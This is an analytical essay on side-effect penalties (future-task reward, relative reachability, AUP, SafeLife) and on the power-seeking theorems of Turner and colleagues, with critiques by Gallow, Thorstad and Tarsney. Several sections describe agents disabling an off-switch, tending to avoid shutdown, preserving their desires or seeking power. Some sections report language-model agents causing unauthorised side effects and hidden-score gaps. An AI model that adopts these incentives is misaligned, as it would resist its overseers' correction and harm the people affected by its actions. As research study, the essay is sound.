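From x₁ the agent can complete only the task whose goal is x₁. From x₀ it can complete either, although x₁ is one step away and so worth γ rather than 1. Leaving aside the reward for the first moment, which is the same in both cases, the agent's added rewards are

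- γβ · F(1) if it lets the change happen, and
- γβ · (F(0) + γF(1)) if it blocks the change for good.

The agent gets more reward by blocking whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With equal odds and γ = 0.99, it gets about 0.985β by blocking and 0.495β by standing aside. At this γ, it stands aside only if the chance that someone will want x₀ is below about 1 percent.

The wetland agent would have the same motive without any added reward. If it values keeping the wetland for now, it also values stopping a farmer from draining it, because option value depends on what the agent can still do later, regardless of who removes an option.

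### Paying only for what would have stayed possible

To remove the interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent only for future tasks that would have remained possible under the baseline policy. After the agent has acted for some number of steps and reached state *s*, they work out the state *s′* that the baseline policy would have reached in the same time. They then imagine the agent starting from *s* and a reference agent starting from *s′*, both heading for the goal of a future task. The agent gets the reward only when both have reached the goal. If they take N and N′ steps, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number.

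In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ and can never reach x₀. Keeping the food on the plate therefore earns nothing for tasks that need x₀, and it leaves the real agent one step away from x₁. If the two tasks are equally likely, the agent now earns 0.490β for blocking the change and still earns 0.495β for letting it happen.

In general, the larger of N and N′ is at least N′, and γ is less than 1, so no future task can give the agent more than γ to the power N′. An agent that follows the baseline gets exactly this amount, because its state and the reference state are the same. Therefore no policy gets more of the added reward than the baseline over all tasks and steps, so the interference incentive is gone.

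This argument requires a deterministic environment, in which the same actions always lead to the same states. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room that a person may walk into, with a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. If chance events in the agent's world and the reference agent's world are independent, and the agent stands still, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent holds the person back, that probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has a reason to interfere. The incentive would disappear if the person behaved identically in both worlds, because the probability would be 0.9 whether or not the agent interfered. A programmer can make the person's behavior identical in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but it is unclear how anyone would do this in a real room.

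The baseline also removes some behaviour that people might want. If a pipe is leaking near the vase, the flood would happen by default, so the future-task reward no longer gives the robot a reason to reach the valve. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because the robot did not cause the leak. They also take the baseline as given, which is a large assumption for many machines. An earlier paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car removes no options.

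### Damage that comes later

Designers also have to choose when the imagined inaction begins. It can begin at the start of the episode, as in the future-task reward, or just before the agent's latest action. The 2018 paper recommended restarting it at each step, but the 2020 paper recommended beginning at the start of the episode because restarting can miss delayed damage from earlier actions.

Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the agent leaves the door open. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment is penalized when it opens the door, because it can foresee the broken vase. Closing the door later doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means the door stays open and the vase breaks, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. An agent that instead compares its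 situation with having stayed at home all along still has an incentive to close the door.

That longer comparison can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a test from the 2018 paper, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start, so some of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which brought the world back in line with the baseline.

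Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since it undoes something the agent did earlier. But saving the vase on the belt was the task, while opening the door was only a means to reach the shop. The 2020 paper suggests leaving this distinction to the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact rather than for lifting it. This seems reasonable, but the protection against side effects then works only if the designer describes the task carefully.

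### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in small grids. In the sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can remove the dish by taking a longer path to its goal. In the vase grid, a vase stands on the shortest path. The box grid has the corner described above. In the two Soko-coin grids, the agent has to collect two or three coins, which disappear when it takes them. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it cannot get the boxes back out.

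The agents learned with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Some computed the value of future tasks exactly, and others approximated it with a small neural network. The results below are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones. The sushi row counts interferences per episode, and the other rows count side effects. "Exact" and "approximate" refer to agents with the future-task reward.

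| Grid | No added reward | Reversibility reward | Exact, no baseline | Exact, with baseline | Approximate, no baseline | Approximate, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The exact agent with a baseline behaved as intended in all four grids where it could run. It ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3, the hardest grid, so only the approximate agent ran there. That agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no added reward. Adding the baseline cut the approximate agent's interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The baseline made no difference in the other grids, where only the agent causes changes.

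The agent with no added reward left the sushi alone because it had no use for the sushi, so the harmful behaviour in that grid was caused by rewarding an agent for keeping options open without a baseline.

The agents with no added reward damaged everything that stood in their way. But this is weak evidence that agents would not learn to protect their options by themselves, because each episode ended with the current task and no real task followed. An agent that had to put flowers in the vase the next day might learn to spare it. These experiments show that designers can give agents a motive to preserve options, at least in small grids, but they do not test whether an agent with a long series of real tasks would develop that motive by itself.

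### Relative reachability

The future-task reward grew out of the 2018 paper, which subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward instead of adding a bonus. The penalty, called relative reachability, measures how much harder each state is to reach than it would have been under the baseline, averaged over all states. It ignores any state that has become easier to reach. In a deterministic environment, the future-task reward with a baseline gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

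Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that treats breaking a hundred vases as worse than breaking one. The reversibility reward doesn't do this once the agent can no longer return to the starting state. Averaging over states does, but the penalty for each further vase shrinks quickly. Suppose there are ten vases, all combinations of whole and broken count equally, and distances between states don't matter. Breaking the first vase puts half of the states out of reach, and breaking the second puts half of the remainder out of reach. Breaking the tenth removes only about a thousandth of the original states, so an agent that has already broken nine vases has little reason to spare the last one.

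The researchers also tried a grid in which the agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. When they compared the agent with one that had done nothing from the start, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of the penalty that counted only losses, but not under those that also counted gains. This is probably because an agent that has been switched off can reach nothing, so one that disables the switch gains options relative to the baseline and loses none, and therefore avoids a penalty on losses alone.

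The future-task reward with a baseline presumably shares this weakness, since it also doesn't penalize gaining options. The proof about interference doesn't rule this out, because it covers an agent with no task reward, whereas the agent that disabled the switch did so to finish its task.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains of ability as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For an action *a* in state *s*, the agent then receives

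R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the task reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could obtain under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a*. ∅ stands for doing nothing at that step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the formula penalizes both increases and decreases in what the agent could achieve.

Penalising gains discourages many useful actions, because they increase what an agent can do. A robot that picks up a key to fetch something from a locked room is penalised for all the other things the key would let it do. According to the 2018 paper, such penalties can impede desirable changes more than penalties on losses alone.

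Turner and his co-authors generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and the agents still became cautious. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that versions of AUP compared favourably with a reachability method on a range of small grids. These results give some support to the option-preservation argument, because they suggest that an agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals may also leave intact what another goal needs. However, AUP preserves the agent's own abilities, as *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) points out when it proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene instead.

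A follow-up paper proves a limit on the penalty for actions that the agent can undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get between two states in either direction within *k* steps, the maximum reward it can get from one state differs from the maximum from the other by no more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and *k* = 3, this is about 3, while an irreversible change can make a difference of up to 100. The penalty is therefore fairly small if an agent moves a crate and can put it back, but may be large if it wedges the crate in a corner.

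### SafeLife

The follow-up test used a much larger world, Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which turns Conway's Game of Life into a game for learning agents. There, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. An agent might earn points by creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, but it earns nothing for leaving the green patterns alone. The benchmark measures side effects by how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The benchmark's first agents were "performant but not safe".

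In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents with just one auxiliary reward. They let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They compared the AUP agents with an agent trained using the same learning method, PPO, on the task reward alone.

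The AUP agent did best on two of the four tasks. In the least predictable task, where new yellow cells keep appearing at random, it caused 39 percent as many side effects as the ordinary agent and earned 11 percent more reward. In an easy task without those random cells, it caused 28 percent as many side effects and also earned more reward. It did less well in a version with more green cells to avoid, where it caused 63 percent as many side effects and earned less reward than the ordinary agent, and in a task of removing red cells, where it caused about three quarters as many side effects.

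A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in both of those weaker cases, but it also reduced the agent's reward. It failed in the task with random yellow cells, where the agent usually wandered and got no reward. Measuring abilities rather than raw change therefore showed an advantage mainly where the world kept changing by itself.

It is less clear why AUP worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve under many different reward functions, so any one of them can stand in for the rest. If so, adding auxiliary rewards should have helped, or at least done no harm, as it had in the small grids. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula, most of the benefit disappeared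 in three of the four tasks. Perhaps the network helped because it had learned to summarise the board, which would make the "random" reward less arbitrary than it sounds. The researchers also tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on. A large enough λ made an agent stop moving.

### Language-model agents

The future-task reward and AUP date from a time when most agents learned one small game from scratch. No one seems to have published a retest of either on the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for these newer agents' side effects in finished systems. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The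 benchmark counts unauthorised changes whether or not the agent could undo them, so it does not measure lost options.

Designers still add penalties during training. In *RLVP* (2026), penalizing harmful steps reduced harmful actions by language-model agents about sixfold. It had no clear effect on task success, which was only around 10 percent with or without the penalty. The penalty applies to violations that a program can check, so someone has to define those violations in advance, which the future-task reward was meant to make unnecessary.

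Two studies from 2026 tested language models on the old box grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the grid and the possible moves but did not tell them the goal. The models' hidden scores were on average 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible scores. If the penalties match the original grid's, which were at most 10 points, the models left the box somewhere that drew a penalty in most episodes. Çağatan and Zhao do not consider this gap large, and other games in their set produced wider ones.

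Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, told two models how the grid worked but not what was dangerous in it. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Gemini 3 Flash pushed the box into the corner every time in the final round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in at least two episodes out of three. Gallego then let the models revise their own instructions between rounds. When they were shown only the visible reward, they kept pushing the box into the corner, and one set of instructions gained the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction."

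When the models also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, both usually found the detour within two rounds. The warnings came from a score that a designer had written. The test was small, with three seeds and three episodes per round, and the models had no later task that needed the box.

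## What the power-seeking theorems prove about keeping options open

An agent with the future-task reward keeps options open because a designer gave it that reward. Turner and colleagues asked what we can expect of agents without that reward when we know which moves an environment allows but not what the agent is rewarded for. They prove that if the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards the larger set of options.

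### A graph with eight states

The main example for the power-seeking theorems is a small graph. From the starting state, the agent can switch itself off for good or enter a room on the left or right. It can never leave a room after entering it. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state, A or B. In the left room, it can stay in C, but from D it has to return to C at the next step.

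A *visit distribution* records how often the agent will be in each state if it follows a given policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose γ = 0.5, and the agent enters the right room and settles in A. The visit to the start counts 1, the visit to the entrance one step later counts 0.5, and the visits to A count 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 0.5. The value of the policy is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward.

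The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. An agent that is off has only one. An agent in C has two, because it can stay or alternate between C and D. An agent in A can stay, move to B and stay there, or alternate between A and B. Turner and colleagues ignore the last option, because no reward function makes it strictly better than staying in whichever of the two states has the higher reward.

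### POWER

To compare states, Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could get from state *s* under a given reward function, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The weights on the remaining rewards, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction in front divides by that total. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards.

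Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off gets the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so being off has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in A can settle in the better of two states. The higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so A has a POWER of 2/3. C falls in between, at about 0.58 when γ = 0.99, because the agent can visit D only every other step.

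If an agent can reach *n* states in one step and stay in any of them, POWER is n/(n + 1). The second state adds 1/6 to POWER, but the tenth state adds less than 0.01, so an agent with many options gains little from one more. When γ is near 1, moves that the agent can quickly undo also change POWER very little, for the same reason that the AUP penalty on them is small.

The calculation resembles the one for the wetland, where waiting was also worth the expected maximum of several uncertain values. In the wetland case the agent was uncertain, but here only the observer is, because the agent in the graph knows its reward function from the start. If A has the highest reward, a patient agent goes right, settles in A and never uses B. An observer who doesn't know which state the agent prefers should expect it to choose the room with more candidates. The theorems therefore show that the best destination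 more often lies in the direction with more destinations, not that the agent values having spare options.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the agent's only possible reward is for being off, being off has the most POWER. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. With eight states and eight different rewards, there are 40,320 versions. One action *tends to be optimal* over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other.

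For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. There are eight such reward functions, one for each state. The agent does best by entering a room under six of them and by switching itself off under one. Under the eighth, only the starting state gives a reward, so all the agent's next actions are equally good.

This count gives every version the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. The definition also allows a tie.

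### Proposition 6.9: more options

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available to an agent at the same state. Its main condition is that the options after one action (the larger) contain a copy of the options after the other (the smaller). This means that we can swap pairs of states so that every visit distribution the smaller action allows becomes one that the larger action allows. The agent must also be unable to reach the states beyond these two actions without taking one of them, or an equivalent action, at the current state. Under these conditions, the larger action tends to be optimal at every discount factor. It also tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't return to the current state after taking the smaller action.

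In the graph, going right is the larger action and going left is the smaller one. Swap A with C, B with D, and the two entrances with each other. Every route through the left room then becomes a route through the right room. Now take any reward function R under which left is better than right, and let R′ be the version with the rewards swapped in the same way. Then

Right(R′) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(R′),

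where Right(R′) is the best value the agent can get by going right under R′, and so on. The outer inequalities hold because the right room can do everything the left room can. So right is better than left under R′. Each version that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so left can never win the count.

Some reward functions that favour going right have no counterpart that favours going left. If B and D each give a reward of 1 and there is no reward elsewhere, the agent can collect a reward at every step in B but only at every other step in D, so it goes right. The swap leaves this reward function unchanged, so it still favours going right.

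The proof is short because the condition is strict. If the agent had to walk through one more hallway to reach the right room, the left routes would have no exact copy, even though the right room would still contain everything the left one does. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. They also suggest that the proposition implies optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, but others dispute this.

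All three moves from the start are irreversible. The proposition predicts which one the agent will make, but not that the agent will delay making one.

### Theorem 6.13: final states and shutdown

Proposition 6.9 does not cover switching off in this graph. An agent that switches off stays in the same state from the next step onwards, while an agent that goes right has to pass through an entrance first, so no swap of states turns one route into the other.

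This gap matters for impatient agents. Suppose four of the eight states have a reward of 1, the others have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and γ is only 0.05. Switching off is optimal whenever the off state has a reward of 1, because the agent then gets 1 at every later step. Going right may be worse than another move even when the right entrance has a reward of 1, because the agent has to go on to A or B, and both may have lower rewards. Apart from that, the two actions do equally well, so switching off is optimal in more of the shuffled versions than going right is.

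Turner and colleagues' claim about shutdown instead assumes an agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case γ = 1. Only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters to such an agent, not the rewards it collects along the way. Turner and colleagues call a set of these shares a *recurrent state distribution*. For example, an agent might spend all its time in A, or half in C and half in D.

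Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and no pattern outside the two sets that could be strictly best shares a state with them. Then for most reward functions, in the sense above, average-optimal agents are at least as likely to end up in the larger set, and an extra hallway no longer affects this result.

A corollary applies this to any single state in which an agent could stay forever. If at least one other such state is available, average-optimal agents tend to end up somewhere else. A robot may still idle in the middle of a room for a while, because the corollary implies only that it will tend not to stay there for good. But a robot can't leave the off state, so if its best long-run pattern lies elsewhere, it has to avoid switching off at all.

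When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly, switching off is still the best long-run choice in the eight-state graph about 24 percent of the time. The share can be much smaller in larger environments. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, with a "game over" state in which nothing further happens. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns, so avoiding immediate death tends to be average-optimal, even though most reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

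Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorems don't prove this, since they don't include resources or other agents. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues leave the matching claim about which actions are optimal for later work.

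An appendix gives an example in which most optimal agents do not seek POWER, so the claim that they tend to is not true by definition. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. POWER averages how much the agent can get, so a few large gains can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions favor it, regardless of the size of the gain.

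POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. They describe a state that leads to three outcomes, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. Its POWER is high, yet an agent still learning its environment would have more control in a state with two easily reached outcomes. They also caution that people rarely train optimal policies and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner later extended the results beyond optimal policies, and also came to doubt how informative they are about trained agents.

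### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks a similar question about desires instead of rewards. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires about whole histories of the world. We have no reason to expect her to like one history more than another, and we can't infer how much she likes one from how much she likes the others. In Turner and colleagues' graph, a state gives the same reward however the agent reached it, but Sia may care how she got there.

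In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, Gallow shows that she is biased towards those that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a normal distribution. She may value an act with a certain result very highly or very little. The value of an act with four equally likely results is the average of four random numbers, so its standard deviation is half as large. This makes the act more likely to have a middling value, and acts with middling values seldom rank first. The bias can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities of choosing three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

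He finds two more biases when choices lead to further choices. One is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps her present desires, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. Keeping them lets her take the better of two histories instead of being limited to one. If the appeal of each of the three histories is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three, for the same reason that A has more POWER than being off.

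The other bias is towards having more choices later. In Gallow's example, a game offers a new prize every day, and Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits on the first day nine times in ten. This supports the central idea in Turner and colleagues' results without requiring their kind of reward function.

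But having more choices later is different from surviving. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow points out that if Sia picks a complete plan in advance, she will probably play, other things equal, because most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette.

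In this game, the bias towards having later choices conflicts with the bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose there are at most two rounds, Sia's desires are normally distributed, and each plan has its own separate possible histories. Not playing is then the most likely of her three plans, at about 36 percent, because it leaves nothing to chance. Playing once and then stopping has a probability of about 33 percent, and playing twice about 31 percent, so she plays the first round about 64 percent of the time. The prospect of later choices doesn't make her careful to stay alive, because dying is just another history that she may like or dislike.

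The theorems make no prediction about this game, because no plan that starts with roulette contains an exact copy of the safe option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their condition hard to satisfy. This seriously limits the theorems' usefulness for predicting caution, since the choice between a safe option and an irreversible gamble is the kind of case that matters.

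Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely than some alternatives without making it likely. In a one-off choice among three acts, an agent with random desires has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each act.

### Thorstad on shuffled rewards and Dreamland

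Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the step from shuffled rewards to real agents. An agent maximises the reward it has, or its expected reward if it is uncertain, and shuffled versions of that reward do not affect its decision. The number of shuffled versions that favour keeping options open therefore matters only if designers or environments could easily have produced one of the shuffled versions instead. Thorstad argues that this needs to be shown and that the theorems do not show it.

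He gives the example of an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the moral values of these acts rank something other than helping highest. It doesn't follow that an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation is likely to harm her.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate Thorstad's objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find versions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting versions does not establish how difficult the design problem is. Thorstad's objection seems right as far as it goes. The theorems are a reason not to choose rewards carelessly, but they don't establish how often careful designers fail.

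Thorstad's most original argument replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count different sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything in the two rooms, so the theorems imply that most reward functions make going there optimal. If Dreamland has 100 states and the only alternative is the right room, a patient agent whose rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution would choose Dreamland about 98 percent of the time.

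Thorstad thinks either response to this case is awkward for Turner and colleagues. They might reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep states as nearly the same and value them alike. But then counting states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown also relies on counting states. Or they might accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could avoid the danger by offering agents Dreamland.

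The first response is more plausible, and it weakens the theorems. If all 100 sheep states give the same reward, Dreamland counts as one random draw and the right room as two, so the agent chooses Dreamland only a third of the time. Its behaviour depends on whether the reward differs between the states, which the graph does not show. The future-task reward had the same problem with the scratched floor.

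Thorstad overstates the theorems' reach in one respect. He presents the result about preserving options as covering shutdown in the eight-state graph at every discount factor. The result does not apply there because being off has no copy in either room, and the impatient agent above is a counterexample.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney responds to both critics by rebuilding the argument without rewards for states. His agent moves through a decision tree towards final outcomes and maximises the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function. The distribution of utilities must treat all outcomes alike, allow every pattern of preferences, and exclude agents that are indifferent among all outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney measures its power by comparing these sets.

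If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch also lets the agent improve on each of the other branch's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. These results don't require symmetry between states, because both branches lead to the same outcomes.

Gallow warns that results like this can be nearly trivial. If we define power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, power is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept at least some small risk to reach it. With a little idealisation, his results also cover survival, because an agent that is off can bring about only one lottery, and it could bring about the same one by staying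 on and doing nothing.

This is a better argument about shutdown than counting states, and it largely avoids the Dreamland objection. Extra sheep states give an agent no further influence over the outside world, so they add to its power only if its utility function distinguishes them. The idealisation could fail, though, because people may react differently to a machine that is on but idle than to one that is off, and an agent may care about being off in itself.

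Tarsney also shows a problem with comparing branches by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states, when neither branch contains the other. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙ or ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lower branch contains a copy of the upper one plus an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so each branch is chosen half the time. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because any agent that prefers it to going up would go down even without it.

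In many choices, even relabelling the outcomes gives no ranking. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out its least favourite outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of its favourite outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected utility of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

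Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of branches by power can predict random agents' choices without more information about their goals. More detailed assumptions don't always help. If the four utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, an agent is equally likely to choose either branch, because the first is better exactly when the average of the agent's two middle utilities is above the midpoint between its best and worst.

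Most decisions about irreversible changes involve losing some options and gaining others. Draining a wetland does this, and so does using up a battery to save a vase. Agents tend to prefer more options, but that tendency may not help us predict these choices at all until we know what the agent wants.

Tarsney expects the results to give better predictions for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would favour that position, unless the agent's other prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up too much. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for so much control, he thinks we may learn little from the results. The prediction is therefore weakest for the everyday trade-offs in which people hope agents will be careful.

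## Whether the theorems protect things the agent does not care about

Breaking a vase looks like an easier case than draining a wetland, because it only takes options away. A robot that leaves the vase whole can still break it later, so breaking it now adds no options and permanently removes the option of keeping it whole. Turner and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a room containing a vase. They wrote that Proposition 6.9, their result that the action with more options tends to be optimal, "suggests" that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. If so, the theorems give some protection to things the designer forgot to mention.

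### The exchange about the vase

In 2021, a commenter replying to Turner's online explanation of the paper called the vase a counterexample, because a robot optimising a reward function that doesn't depend on the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. Turner answered that breaking the vase is optimal for fewer reward functions than sparing it is. The robot can do strictly more with a whole vase, including breaking it later, so swapping the rewards of certain states turns any reward function that favours breaking it into one that favours sparing it.

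The commenter responded with another swap, which takes any reward function and exchanges the rewards of every two states that differ only in whether the vase is whole. A reward function that favoured a whole vase now favours a broken one, and one that doesn't depend on the vase stays the same. So the reward functions that favour a whole vase cannot outnumber those that favour a broken one, and there are also the reward functions that don't depend on the vase.

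Turner then said he had underspecified his claim and had meant that "most agents will not immediately break the vase", though they might tend to break it eventually. He thought the commenter was right about where a patient agent ends up, and that he himself was right about the agent's next action at any discount factor. The commenter thought the same swap defeated the narrower claim too, and they did not reach agreement. The current version of the paper says that optimal policies tend to avoid "immediately" breaking the vase.

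Turner also explained that he wrote "suggest" rather than "prove" because the proposition's conditions may fail, depending on the environment. He thought they might narrowly fail even in the grid he had drawn, but would hold if the robot could move the vase without destroying it.

### Two rooms and a vase

A small model is enough to check both claims. A robot passes a vase in a hallway and later settles for good in room A or room B. If it leaves the vase whole in the hallway, it can still break the vase before settling, so it has four possible end states, which are either room with the vase whole or broken. If it breaks the vase in the hallway, only two end states remain. The robot earns reward only for its end state.

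Suppose the designer wants the robot in room A and hasn't thought about the vase. The two end states in room A then have a reward of 1, and the two in room B have a reward of 0. There are six ways to arrange these rewards among the end states.

| End states that pay 1 | Best action if sparing costs nothing | Best action if sparing needs a small detour |
|---|---|---|
| A whole, A broken | either | break |
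| B whole, B broken | either | break |
| A whole, B whole | spare | spare |
| A broken, B broken | either | break |
| A whole, B broken | either | break |
| A broken, B whole | either | break |

Turner and colleagues' definition of "tends to be optimal" counts only strict preferences. When sparing the vase has no drawback, sparing is strictly better in one of the six versions, breaking is strictly better in none, and the two tie in the other five, so Turner's narrower claim is correct here. The commenter's swap exchanges the third and fourth rows, but it doesn't turn a robot that must spare the vase now into one that must break it now, because a robot that wants the vase broken can break it later.

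However, the designer's own reward function is one of the five that are tied. If sparing the vase requires any detour, however short, breaking it becomes the better choice under all five. Proposition 6.9 doesn't contradict this, because it requires an exact copy, which the extra steps of a detour generally rule out. So the proposition doesn't apply to the robot carrying the box, whose shortest path goes through the vase.

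The commenter is also right about what happens later. The robot in the fourth row may leave the vase alone in the hallway, but it will break the vase before it settles. An owner who wants to keep the vase gains very little from the delay.

### The one-way street

In the commenter's other example, five states are arranged in a row. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, but it can never go back. The last state is equivalent to being switched off.

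Suppose the agent is patient, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The first state has a POWER of 5/6, because the agent can still settle in the best of five states, while the second has a POWER of 4/5. Seeking POWER therefore means staying in the first state. But the first state is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent makes the irreversible move to the second state with a probability of 4/5. It is also more likely than not to move on, again irreversibly, from the second and third states.

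Turner agreed that the POWER-seeking action and the optimal action differ here. He pointed out that the agent still tends to avoid the last state, stopping earlier four times in five. His theorem about final states doesn't favour staying put, because an agent that stays for now can still reach all the states ahead of it. The theorem favours one action over another only if the two lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. The current paper describes this as a fork in the road, and Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

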